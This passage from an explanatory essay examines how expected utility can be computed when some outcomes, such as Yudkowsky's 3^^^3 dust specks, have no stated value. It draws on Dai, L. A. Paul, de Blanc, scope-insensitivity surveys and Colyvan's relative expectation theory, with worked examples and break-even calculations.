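# Partial utility functions: computing expected utility when some outcomes have no value you can state

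## The problem: one missing value can leave an action unevaluated

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit the agent's beliefs and desires. Its standard advice is to assign a number to every possible outcome of an act, average those numbers weighted by probability, and choose the act with the highest average. A utility function supplies the numbers. A partial utility function supplies them for only some outcomes, and a person whose values don't cover extreme or unfamiliar cases seems to have one. The difficulty starts when an act the person is considering could lead to an outcome without a number.

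The best-known outcome of this kind comes from *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist on rationality, published on 30 October 2007. He asked whether you would prefer that one person suffer fifty years of horrible torture or that 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye. You would not be one of the people affected. Each speck is barely noticeable and irritates for a fraction of a second before a blink removes it. Yudkowsky stipulated that the specks have no further effects, so no driver blinks at the wrong moment and crashes.

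Many readers answered with confidence, some for the torture and some for the specks. Others gave no answer, including one who wrote that the mental processes behind any "obvious" verdict had never had to deal with numbers like 3^^^3, which was reason enough to distrust it. Yudkowsky objected that inaction is also a choice. He compared the dilemma to an odd input that crashes a computer program, which reveals a fault in the code even if no ordinary user would ever type it in. The comparison is a good one whichever side of the dilemma one takes, because the reader who withheld an answer had reported this kind of failure.

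The size of the number does the work here, since hardly anyone hesitates over a thousand specks. The notation is due to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who introduced it in 1976 with upward arrows, for which typed text usually substitutes carets. One caret is ordinary exponentiation: 3^3 = 27. Two carets repeat the exponentiation, which gives a tower of three threes to work out from the top down:

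3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three carets repeat the tower-building, so 3^^^3 equals 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high. It is easy to mistake this height for the number itself, as at least one of Yudkowsky's readers did, and to picture 7.6 trillion specks, about a thousand per living person. A tower of only four threes is already 3 raised to the power 7,625,597,484,987, which has about 3.6 trillion digits, whereas common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about eighty.

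### What expected utility theory needs

The theory works with acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the decision-maker can do, a state is a condition of the world outside her control, and an outcome is what she ends up with when she performs a given act in a given state. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · u(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if she does A, and u(o) is the utility of o, a real number.

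The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, for a utility of 5. Leaving it at home gives 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Carrying it therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4, so she should carry it. If the utilities are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the order of the outcomes is the same, but carrying the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Expected utility depends on the distances between outcomes as well as on their order. Someone with a missing value may be quite sure that 3^^^3 specks would be worse than any ordinary misfortune but not know how much worse, which the formula requires.

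The standard way to measure distances of this kind uses lotteries, which are options with a stated probability for each of their prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is found from the lottery between those two that she considers exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is with temperature scales, but once it is fixed, the other numbers follow from her judgments. A utility in effect records which lottery a person considers exactly as good as a certain outcome, so if she has no such judgment about an outcome, this method gives it no utility.

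Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built on the same idea and proved the theorem on which most of the subject rests. It concerns a person's preferences among lotteries and uses four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, either the first is at least as good as the second or the second is at least as good as the first.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
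- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then B combined with some chance of a third thing is at least as good as A combined with the same chance of that same thing.

A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

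The completeness axiom matters most here. It requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. If she answers "I don't know" about even one pair, the theorem doesn't apply to her. The theorem also can't supply the missing preference, because it derives its numbers from a full set of preferences.

Whether completeness is a reasonable demand is disputed, partly because people disagree about what a preference is. Many economists treat preferences as just dispositions to choose. On that view completeness is automatic, since a person faced with two options will end up with one or the other. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgment that one thing is better than another, which makes the axiom much harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more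 people living to sixty. Many decision theorists conclude that rationality governs the judgments a person has but does not require her to have one on every question. Most follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that it be possible to fill in the missing preferences without breaking any of the other rules. A person can meet that requirement and still have no number for 3^^^3 specks, so the requirement permits the gap but does not tell her how to handle it.

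### Dai's statement of the problem

The name "Partial Utility Function Problem" comes from Wei Dai's 2019 post *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*. Dai describes two ways in which human values fall short of what the expected utility formula needs.

One is a mismatch between the terms of people's values and the terms of physics. People's values apply to an everyday picture of the world that contains persons, pains and objects, which Dai calls their native domain or ontology. Physics describes the world differently, and a list of particles has no label showing that some arrangement of them is a person in pain. Dai had earlier illustrated this with a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its goals refer to coins and furniture. If someone replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics, its utility function fails at once because it no longer receives the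 inputs it operates on.

The other shortfall gave the problem its name, and it would remain even if somebody solved the first. Dai observes that the utility function seems only partly defined even within the native ontology. For some states described in everyday terms, it will "throw an error", as a program does with an input it cannot process. His example is his own reaction when the number of people becomes large enough, as in the case of the 3^^^3 specks. People, eyes and dust are familiar, so a better translation between physics and common sense would not help him here. He then asks how an expected utility calculation should treat these "I don't know" values.

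The post does not propose a method for handling these gaps, even tentatively, or say where they begin. Dai adds that he has simplified, since real values might return a more or less random answer where they ought to return none. He then turns to a second problem: how someone who adopts a new decision theory should carry their old values over into it. Most of the replies took up that second problem. The commenter who came closest to addressing the first doubted that humanity could formulate its goals well enough for a formal decision theory by its own efforts, even over centuries, and suggested working instead on gradually widening the range of decisions that people can make sensibly. This may well be good advice, but someone who has to act soon still needs to know what to do about the missing value in her calculation.

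### From a missing term to a missing total

In mathematics, a partial function gives an output for some inputs and none for others. For example, 1/x has a value for every number except zero, where it is undefined rather than equal to 0. A sum that includes an undefined term is also undefined, so "59 plus 1/0" has no answer, and multiplying 1/0 by a small number before adding it does not change that. Similarly, an error in one spreadsheet cell produces an error in the total, however many of the other cells contain valid numbers.

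Expected utility is a sum of this type. If u(o) is undefined for even one outcome o that an act might produce, the act has no expected utility. This strict result holds whether the chance of o is one in two or one in a trillion. The only exception is a probability of exactly zero, because the sum can leave out an outcome that the act cannot produce.

This exception covers fewer cases than it seems to. People who say they would not accept any risk of death for ten dollars still cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to defend the continuity axiom, noting that people constantly take gambles with a minuscule chance of imminent death and a very high chance of some modest reward. It also notes that an absolute rule against killing the innocent is hard to apply under risk, since very many acts carry some small chance of killing an innocent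 person. Most people can say at least roughly how bad a death would be. But if crossing the street instead carried a small chance of an outcome to which they could assign no value at all, the act would have no expected utility.

An outcome with undefined utility drops out of the sum only if its probability is exactly zero. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that a utility function meant for use in this world need not make sense for numbers that are physically impossible in it, and a person who is completely certain that physics rules out 3^^^3 people can ignore that outcome. A person who is only very confident still gives it a positive probability, which keeps the undefined term in the sum. The gaps may also start a long way below 3^^^3. Dai says only that his trouble begins when the number of people is sufficiently large. Elsewhere he mentions futures in which people exist in vast numbers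 of copies, or have merged into group minds without clear boundaries, and giving every such future a probability of exactly zero would take a good deal of confidence.

If every act open to a person has some chance of leading to an outcome with no stated value, the formula ranks none of them, so it can't help her decide even whether to carry an umbrella. Yet people often make such decisions well, so it would be odd to conclude that they have no basis for them. Some part of the strict reading must therefore change, and a case small enough to calculate by hand will help.

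### A small case

Suppose a decision-maker can value three ordinary outcomes: good at 100, middling at 60 and bad at 0. This means she is indifferent between getting the middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the good outcome and a 40 percent chance of the bad one. A fourth outcome, X, is that 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye.

She cannot make a comparable judgment about X. If she could say, for instance, that bad for certain was exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of X and a 90 percent chance of good, then u(X) would be −900, because 0.1 · (−900) + 0.9 · 100 = 0. But she cannot say this for 10 percent or any other percentage, so her utility function is partial, with no value for X.

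She has five possible acts, with these probabilities:

| Act | Good (u = 100) | Middling (u = 60) | Bad (u = 0) | X (u undefined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.899 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A* | 0 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |

Act A is the safe option, the only one of the five that cannot lead to X. Act A* is the same as A except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of X. That chance is absurdly high for 3^^^3 of anything and serves only to keep the arithmetic readable. Act B is tempting because it has an almost nine-in-ten chance of the good outcome. Acts C and D make X likely.

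For the first two acts the formula gives

EU(A) = 1 · 60 = 60

EU(B) = 0.899 · 100 + 0.1 · 0 + 0.001 · u(X) = 89.9 + 0.001 · u(X)

B's ordinary outcomes contribute a total of 89.9, well above A's 60. But as long as u(X) has no value, the last term has no value, so EU(B) has none either.

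## Work out what kind of "I don't know" it is

When the decision-maker has no value for X, what she should do depends on why. If she hasn't finished thinking, she should think more, but if her concepts don't fit the outcome, she could think for years without getting a number. There are at least five possible reasons, and more than one can apply to the same outcome.

### A value not yet worked out

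Suppose someone offers her a job abroad and asks how good it would be on her scale of 0 to 100. She doesn't know, because although she has firm views about pay, climate and distance from her family, she has never combined them for this job. She looks up the salary, spends an evening weighing it against the flights home, and settles on 70. Her values already implied this answer and did not change while she worked it out.

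For some people X is a gap of this kind. If a person believes that the harm of many specks is the number of specks times the harm of one, and she assigns one speck a utility of −0.0001, then u(X) is −0.0001 · 3^^^3. Nobody could write that number out in digits, but her principles determine it. A person who doubts that harms add up this way has a different kind of gap, because she can't find out by arithmetic whether they do.

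To check for this kind of gap, she can ask whether she could find the number by looking up facts or by reasoning from principles she already accepts. If her estimate narrows as she works on it, that suggests she could. Her guesses about the job might run from 40 to 90 at first and from 60 to 80 an hour later. If the range hasn't narrowed after a week, she should suspect a different kind of gap.

### An outcome one has to experience

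In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a person cannot value certain outcomes before she has lived through them. Paul starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Until then she can't know whether it will delight or terrify her, or how intense the feeling will be, so she can't know how good or bad the outcome is. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if a person can find out what it is like only by having it. Her everyday examples are tasting Vegemite, an Australian spread, and having a first child. Having a child is often "personally transformative" too, meaning it changes what the person cares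 about.

The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) describes someone deciding whether to try Vegemite as having no access to her own utility function. Her utility for eating it may well exist, and she would learn it at the first bite, but she can't use it to decide now. This is slightly different from having a utility function that assigns no value to some outcomes.

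Paul thinks that any number the person writes down in the meantime is unjustified, even if it later turns out to be right, because she had no evidence for it. Paul also rules out rough estimates, on the grounds that a prospective parent can't determine the value of having a child with any accuracy. Rules for deciding without probabilities don't help either. To use the maximin rule, for instance, she would choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, so she would still have to know how bad the outcomes are. Even if she split the outcome into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting", she would need to know how delicious or how disgusting.

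Paul's critics doubt that the ignorance is so complete. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences resemble old ones, and that the resemblance often gives a person enough partial knowledge to put probabilities on how desirable she would find the new one. Paul replies that a resemblance helps only someone who already knows the thing the new experience resembles. A person who has tried neither Vegemite nor Marmite learns little from hearing that they taste alike, and looking after a niece is too unlike having a child to be much of a guide. The critics seem to be right about most choices. Someone who has tasted soy sauce and beef stock is not in Mary's position about Vegemite, and few adults are in that position about anything. But Paul is surely right that some values are much harder to estimate from outside than people suppose.

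You can tell which kind it is by asking whether having the experience once would give you the number. It would for Vegemite but not for X, because anyone who has had dust in her eye already knows what each of the 3^^^3 people would feel, and nobody feels the total. The problem with the decision-maker's judgement about X is therefore not a lack of experience with dust specks.

### Concepts that do not apply

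Some questions about value have no answer because they make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of asking whether the number four or the colour blue is tastier. Nobody has to make that choice, but Wei Dai's 2012 post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a version of the problem that could matter. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's new model of the world does not contain the things its goals refer to, such as the coins and furniture in the robot's goals.

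Dai suggests that people are in the robot's position but have found a way around it. When we learn physics, we keep our everyday model of the world and consult physics where it improves our predictions, so we never have to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. Dai calls this "rather clever" but doubts that it will work in a future of copied and merged minds. For example, a complete physical description of a group mind might not settle how many people it contains. A decision-maker whose values depend on that number would then be unable to value the outcome. She can recognise this kind of gap by imagining that she knows all the physical facts and checking whether a question her values depend on is still open. When a reader of the post asked for an example from ordinary life, the reply was the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain.

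Another reader thought the difficulty was smaller than it looked. They argued that the physical world produces our everyday model through our senses and brains, and the model produces our value judgements, so the two processes together already take us from the physical world to a value. De Blanc (2011) had built a procedure on a similar idea in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc's agent has an old model with a utility for every state and a new model, which it now believes, with no utilities. The procedure finds the translation from new states to old ones that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible, then gives each new state the utility of whatever it translates to.

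In his example, the agent at first believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so that square has a utility of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. With the old squares labelled 1 to 4 and the new ones a to e, the procedure goes as follows.

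1. Write down both models. For each square, record where each step leads and what the agent sees there. In the old model a step left from 4 leads to 3, and in the new model a step left from e leads to d.
2. Propose a translation from new squares to old ones, and another from old squares back to new ones. Either may be uncertain, so that a new square translates to 2 with one probability and to 3 with another.
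3. Check how well each model can stand in for the other. The new model predicts that a step left from e leads to d. The detour through the old model should give the same prediction. In de Blanc's best solution e translates to 4, a step left leads to 3, and 3 translates back to d with probability 0.715 and to c with probability 0.283. The detour therefore gives the correct answer a probability of 0.715.
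4. Do this for every square and both steps, then in the opposite direction, and compare what the two models predict the agent will see. Add up all the discrepancies. De Blanc measures them by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second gives less probability to what the first predicts.
5. Adjust both translations until the total is as small as possible. De Blanc's program began with random translations and improved them little by little. It ended up at several different solutions, so he kept the best of ten runs.
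6. Give each new square the average utility of the old squares it translates to, weighted by probability.

The best run produced this translation:

| New square | Old square it translates to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 0 |
| c | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 |
| d | 3 | 0 |
| e | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions that, at a stretch, one might tell it to stop a square short because the corridor is longer than it had thought. But translating d to 4 scores badly, since an agent at d sees neither end and the old model predicts that an agent at 4 sees the right end. Square c has no exact counterpart and is translated to a mixture of old squares. If the old squares had been worth 0, 10, 20 and 30, c would be worth about 15, halfway between the values of its neighbours.

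De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the computation is infeasible for large models. Dai also raises the possibility that no principled translation exists for human values, because evolution put our everyday model together piecemeal.

A simpler obstacle for X is that the procedure carries old values over to a new model and cannot create a value that the old one lacked. If square 4 had no utility, square e would have none either, and X has none in the everyday model. De Blanc comes closer to this problem at the end of his paper, where he imagines an agent that has a single model and utilities for only some of its states, and would have to generalise them to the rest. He left that for others to solve.

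### Options that are incomparable

A person may have all the facts and concepts she needs and still find an outcome neither better nor worse than the alternative. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. (Some philosophers call such options "incommensurable" and use "incomparable" only when no positive relation holds between them.) The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, so one might conclude that they are equally good.

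The small-improvement test checks that conclusion. If the legal career paid a dollar more, it would be slightly better than the original. If the original was exactly as good as the musical career, the improved version must also be better than the musical career. But for most people the extra dollar doesn't settle the choice, so the two careers were not equally good. The idea is older than Raz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version about preferences to R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

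In the specks example, the small improvement is to remove one speck. Someone who hesitates between fifty years of torture for one person and 3^^^3 specks will still hesitate after that change. If she had thought the two outcomes exactly equally bad, she should now prefer the specks. She is therefore not indifferent, and giving both outcomes the same utility would be a mistake.

The test alone cannot show that the options are incomparable. For that, she would have to know that neither is better, and she knows only that she can't tell which is better. Suppose the legal career is worth 70 to her and the musical one 75, but she can estimate each only to within ten points. An extra dollar, worth perhaps a thousandth of a point, will not end her hesitation. She behaves like someone for whom the careers are incomparable, even though the musical career is better for her.

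Another rival explanation, besides ignorance, is that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, with borderline cases that no count of hairs would settle. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test does not separate incomparability from this sort of indeterminacy. Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but she thinks a fourth relation can hold between them, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Thomas Raleigh points out that the argument also assumes transitivity. Someone who instead assumed that every pair of options is comparable could use the same cases to conclude that transitivity fails.

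To tell ignorance from incomparability, the decision-maker has to ask whether knowing more would end her hesitation. If a year in a law office and a year in an orchestra would end it, she was ignorant. If she is certain that she has every relevant fact and has finished thinking, but still hesitates, incomparability is more likely, though vagueness remains possible. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) mentions another test, which counts two options as incomparable if a person would pay a small price to postpone choosing between them. But a person might also pay because she expects to learn something during the delay, and if the delay would bring neither facts nor time to think, it is hard to see why she would pay.

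The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has looked at huge improvements as well as small ones and thinks there is a way around that argument too. She suggests that if there are cases of incomparability, they arise from one of the options itself, which is hard to class as positive, negative or fairly neutral. X is a poor candidate for incomparability by that standard, since almost everyone who hesitates over 3^^^3 specks agrees that they would be bad.

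### A number that is only noise

In the cases so far, the decision-maker knew that she had no answer. Dai cautioned that a person's values might instead return more or less random numbers outside the range where they work properly. This is harder to notice, because the calculation still gives a result when a number such as −900 is meaningless.

The best-known evidence that such numbers occur comes from surveys. Economists use a method called contingent valuation, which means asking people how much they would pay for something that no market sells, such as a clean coastline. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Exxon expected the method to feature in the claims against it and hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to examine it. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed people at shopping malls about preventing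 the deaths of migratory waterfowl. The number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, depending on the version of the questionnaire, which covered the range of deaths in real spills. If people cared about the birds, they should have offered more to save more of them. The average offers usually quoted from the study are $80, $78 and $88, so a hundred times as many birds raised the average by a tenth, an effect economists call scope insensitivity.

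Exxon had an obvious interest in the result, but Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes in the foreword to the 2010 edition that the company did not influence which topics they chose or how they did the work. The more substantial criticism concerns the surveys. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, concedes that surveys sometimes produce insensitive answers but blames poor design. Respondents may treat a badly described good as a symbol of something larger, or doubt that anyone will provide it. He found more than thirty tests that used separate groups of respondents, and he argues that insensitivity is not the typical result. He also reexamined the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's much-repeated finding that people would pay only slightly more to protect all the lakes in Ontario than those in one small part of it. Carson estimated from Kahneman's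 graph that they would pay 50 percent more.

It is harder to say whether 50 percent more is enough. A panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had listed "inadequate responsiveness" to scope among the faults that make a survey unreliable, but in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), Chapman, Bishop and colleagues were still arguing with Desvousges and two co-authors about what counts as adequate. Carson himself stresses that the usual test checks only whether people pay more when they get more, not how much more they pay. Expected utility depends on how much more, so even people who pass the test might have utilities that are no use in the formula.

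None of these experiments involved anything like 3^^^3 people, so they are only indirect evidence about such judgements. People see numbers like 200,000 in newspapers, and if good survey design makes their answers respond to numbers of that size, it does so by helping them understand what they would be paying for. Nobody can offer comparable help with 3^^^3. The decision-maker probably feels much the same about 3^^^3 specks as about a trillion, so a utility based on that feeling reflects how she pictures a very large crowd and has little to do with X.

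She can look for noise by asking herself the same question in different words. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of two programmes for a polluted beach, one that would clean it completely for $750,000 a year and one that would clean it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48 percent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people instead named the cost at which the partial clean-up would be as good as the complete one, and only 12 percent of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. The two methods should agree, so at least one of them measured something other than a settled preference. People also sometimes answer differently when they see the same pair of options again, but that variation looks random, whereas the effect of rewording is predictable.

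The decision-maker can try this on X. Suppose somebody presses her for a number, and she gives the 10 percent answer that puts u(X) at −900. The next day the same person asks which gamble between X and good would be exactly as good as the middling outcome for certain, and she names one with a 20 percent chance of X. Then

0.2 · u(X) + 0.8 · 100 = 60

which gives u(X) = −100. If −900 had been right, she should have answered 4 percent. Neither number deserves a place in her calculation until she can explain the difference.

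Even if her answers had agreed, they could still have been unsound. The averages in the bird study barely changed from one version to the next, when they should have. She should also change something that ought to matter, such as the number of people, and see whether her answer changes.

This decision-maker can't calculate the value of X unless she accepts some principle about how harms add up. Experience would not help, and her concepts already apply to X. She may not know how bad X is, X may be incomparable with some of the alternatives, or the matter may be indeterminate. Any number she forces herself to give is likely to be noise. The responses open to her depend on which of these explanations is correct.

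| Kind of gap | Example | How to recognise it | Responses that could suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet worked out | The job abroad | Facts and reasoning narrow the range | Finish the work, after checking that the answer could change the decision |
| Needs experience | Vegemite | Having the experience once would supply the number | Try it on a small scale if possible; otherwise put probabilities on how good it might be |
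| Concepts do not apply | The number of people in a group mind | A question the values depend on stays open after all the physical facts are in | Translate the old values into the new model; avoid acts that lead there |
| Incomparable | Law and music | A small improvement settles nothing, and neither do further facts | Keep a range of values instead of one number, with a rule for choosing when the range gives no verdict |
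| Noise | −900 one day and −100 the next | Rewording changes the number, or changing the quantity does not | Discard the number and treat the value as missing; extend a principle that works for smaller quantities |

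## Check whether the gap can change the decision

The decision-maker may not need a value for X. A missing value matters only if different values would lead to different choices, and she can often check this without having any idea what the value is.

### Cancel what both acts share

Suppose she has to choose between B and A*. Each carries a 0.001 chance of X, so on the strict reading neither has an expected utility. She can still write the sums out with u(X) left blank:

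EU(B) = 89.9 + 0.001 · u(X)

EU(A*) = 0.999 · 60 + 0.001 · u(X) = 59.94 + 0.001 · u(X)

Any finite value for u(X) adds the same amount to both lines, so B leads by 29.96 whether X is a minor nuisance or worse than every war in history. She should choose B, and she can ignore X for this choice.

She can rank B above A* without subtracting the undefined value of X from itself, which would leave an undefined result, as 1/0 − 1/0 does. B is a 0.001 chance of X and otherwise a gamble between good and bad worth 89.9/0.999, or about 89.99. A* is the same chance of X and otherwise the middling outcome, worth 60. She prefers the gamble to the middling outcome, and under the independence axiom, combining each with the same chance of the same third outcome preserves that order. If she accepts the axiom, she should therefore prefer B to A* even if she has no opinion about X.

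The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed a general method of this kind in 2008, called relative expectation theory. Instead of finding a total for each act and comparing the totals, one finds the difference between the acts in each state and averages the differences. In the slightly extended version given by Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, the relative expected utility of act a over act a′ is

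REU(a, a′) = Σ P(s) · (u(a, s) − u(a′, s))

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability of s, and u(a, s) is the utility of what a leads to in s. The sum counts only if it comes to the same total in whatever order one adds the terms. An act is permissible if its relative expected utility over every alternative is zero or more, and impermissible if it is negative over any of them.

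If a single random draw decides what B and A* lead to, the calculation is:

| Probability of state | B leads to | A* leads to | Probability times difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | X | X | 0 |
| 0.1 | Bad (0) | Middling (60) | −6 |
| 0.899 | Good (100) | Middling (60) | 35.96 |
| Total | | | 29.96 |

The zero in the first row comes from treating X as exactly as good as itself. Colyvan's theory did not have to deal with outcomes like X, because it assumes that every outcome has a real number as its utility. It was meant for acts whose expected utility is still infinite or undefined. In the St. Petersburg game, for example, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and gets 2^(n−1) units of utility if that takes n tosses. Each possible value of n adds half a unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more for every n. It is plainly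 the better game, but comparing expected utilities does not show this, because both are infinite. Its relative expected utility over the St. Petersburg game is 1.

Similar games may matter in real decisions. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) describes a model in which life spreads through space in isolated clusters, each of which may die out or found new ones. If future lives might be good or bad on average, the total value of the future has no defined expectation. For anyone who gives this model a positive probability, however small, no act has an expected value, not even choosing one breakfast cereal over another. Relative expectation theory gives sensible answers in the simpler cases. It ranks the two cereals equally if the agent has no evidence that they would affect the future differently, and it ranks saving a child today above doing nothing, because the far future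 has the same prospects either way.

The umbrella decision is another case of this kind. As far as the walker can tell, carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance that 3^^^3 people get dust in their eyes, so that chance cancels when she compares her options, and she can decide based on the rain.

### When the gap does not cancel

The calculation for B and A* assumed that one draw decided both acts. If separate draws decided them, B could lead to X in a state where A* led to the middling outcome. The difference in that state would be u(X) − 60, which has no value, so the method could not continue even though neither act would be better or worse than before.

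Colyvan's theory has the same trouble with its own examples. The Pasadena game pays alternating gains and losses whose probability-weighted sum depends on the order of addition, and the Altadena game pays one unit more whatever the number of tosses. If both games use the same coin, Altadena is better by 1. If each has its own coin, the positive and negative differences both have infinite sums, so the relative expected utility is undefined. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, accept that the theory does not solve all the relevant problems. They suggest matching up states with the same probability, but Meacham points out that this fails if one coin is very slightly biased.

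Meacham's solution ignores the states. It ranks each act's outcomes from worst to best, then compares the worst part of one act with the worst part of the other, and so on upwards. This works for B and A* if the decision-maker is sure that X is worse than the bad outcome. X then takes up the worst 0.001 of probability in both acts, so she compares it only with itself. She needs to know X's rank, but not how much worse it is than the other outcomes.

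Relative expectation theory also has difficulty when the act you choose affects the probabilities of the states. In Meacham's example, you can bet 2 units or 1 unit that a friend's coin will land tails. If you make the big bet, the friend hears about it and uses a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails. If you make the small bet, the coin is fair. The big bet has an expected utility of 2/3 and the small one 0, so ordinary expected utility theory ranks the big bet higher. Relative expectation theory can't compare them, because its formula needs a single probability for heads and that probability depends on the bet. Lining up the outcomes from worst to best solves this problem too.

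None of these repairs helps when the acts have different chances of X. B has a 0.001 chance and A has none, so the difference between them, 29.9 + 0.001 · u(X), still includes the missing value. Wilkinson finds the same limit in relative expectation theory, which can't compare two acts that give humanity different chances of surviving into the far future. He considers this a serious failing because people face such choices. The theory he uses instead removes an equal amount of probability from the best and worst ends of each act, compares what remains, and takes the limit as that amount shrinks to zero. That works for his cases because all the outcomes have values. For B, removing more than 0.001 would exclude X, but X returns once the amount falls below 0.001, so the limit still depends on u(X).

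### Find the break-even value

When X doesn't cancel, the decision-maker can work out how bad it would have to be to change her choice. Suppose that one act has a chance p of X and the other a chance q, and that their other outcomes contribute S and T to the two totals. The acts are equally good when

u(X) = (T − S) / (p − q)

This is the break-even value. For B and A it is (60 − 89.9) / (0.001 − 0) = −29,900, so B beats A if and only if u(X) is above −29,900. Good is 100 above bad, so at the break-even value X is 299 times as far below bad as bad is below good.

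She can compare u(X) with −29,900 by considering a gamble with one chance in 300 of X and 299 chances in 300 of the good outcome. If u(X) were exactly −29,900, she would be indifferent between this gamble and the bad outcome for certain. If she prefers the gamble, she places u(X) above −29,900 and should choose B. If she prefers the bad outcome, she should choose A. This is easier than saying how bad X is, because she only has to compare one gamble with one certain outcome.

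She can do the same for the other acts:

| Act compared with A | Its lead over A | When it beats A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 29.9 + 0.001 · u(X) | u(X) above −29,900 |
| C | −59 + 0.99 · u(X) | u(X) above about 59.6 |
| D | −10 + 0.5 · u(X) | u(X) above 20 |
| A* | −0.06 + 0.001 · u(X) | u(X) above 60 |

If she is sure that X is worse than the bad outcome, u(X) is below 0, and C, D and A* all have lower expected utility than A. She can reject these three acts, including the two most likely to lead to X, without giving X a value, and then has to choose only between A and B.

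She could also settle that choice if X were milder. If X were a thousand people each getting a dust speck, she might have no idea whether to call it −5 or −50, but she would be sure it was above −29,900. She may also be able to bound u(X) by comparing X with another outcome. Suppose she puts fifty years of torture for one person at −20,000 and is convinced that no number of dust specks could be as bad. Then u(X) is above −20,000 and she should choose B. More generally, a range of possible values for u(X) is enough to settle the choice if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold.

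Her two attempts at a number for X, −900 and −100, were probably noise. If so, they tell us neither X's exact value nor which side of −29,900 it is on, and the fact that both are above −29,900 is not evidence that B is safe.

With 3^^^3 people, it's hard to tell even which side of the line X is on, because that depends almost entirely on how harms add up. If each speck adds −0.0001, 299 million specks are enough to reach −29,900. That is less than one speck per person in the United States, so 3^^^3 specks put X far below the line. But if there is a limit to how bad any number of specks can be, X may well be above the line. So she can't answer the break-even question without the principle she was missing in the first place.

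Making X less likely doesn't help much either. If B's chance of X were one in a trillion and its other outcomes still contributed 89.9, the break-even value would be about −29.9 trillion. On the simple adding view, 299 quadrillion specks would reach it, which is negligible beside 3^^^3. This also weakens the argument from cancellation. Suppose carrying the umbrella raised the chance of X by one in 10^100. The walker would normally ignore such a small difference, but if harms add without limit, it would outweigh everything she knows about the rain. Someone who holds that view can rely on cancellation only if the chances are equal, or if the difference between them is tiny even next to one in 3^^^3.

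### Describe the outcome more broadly

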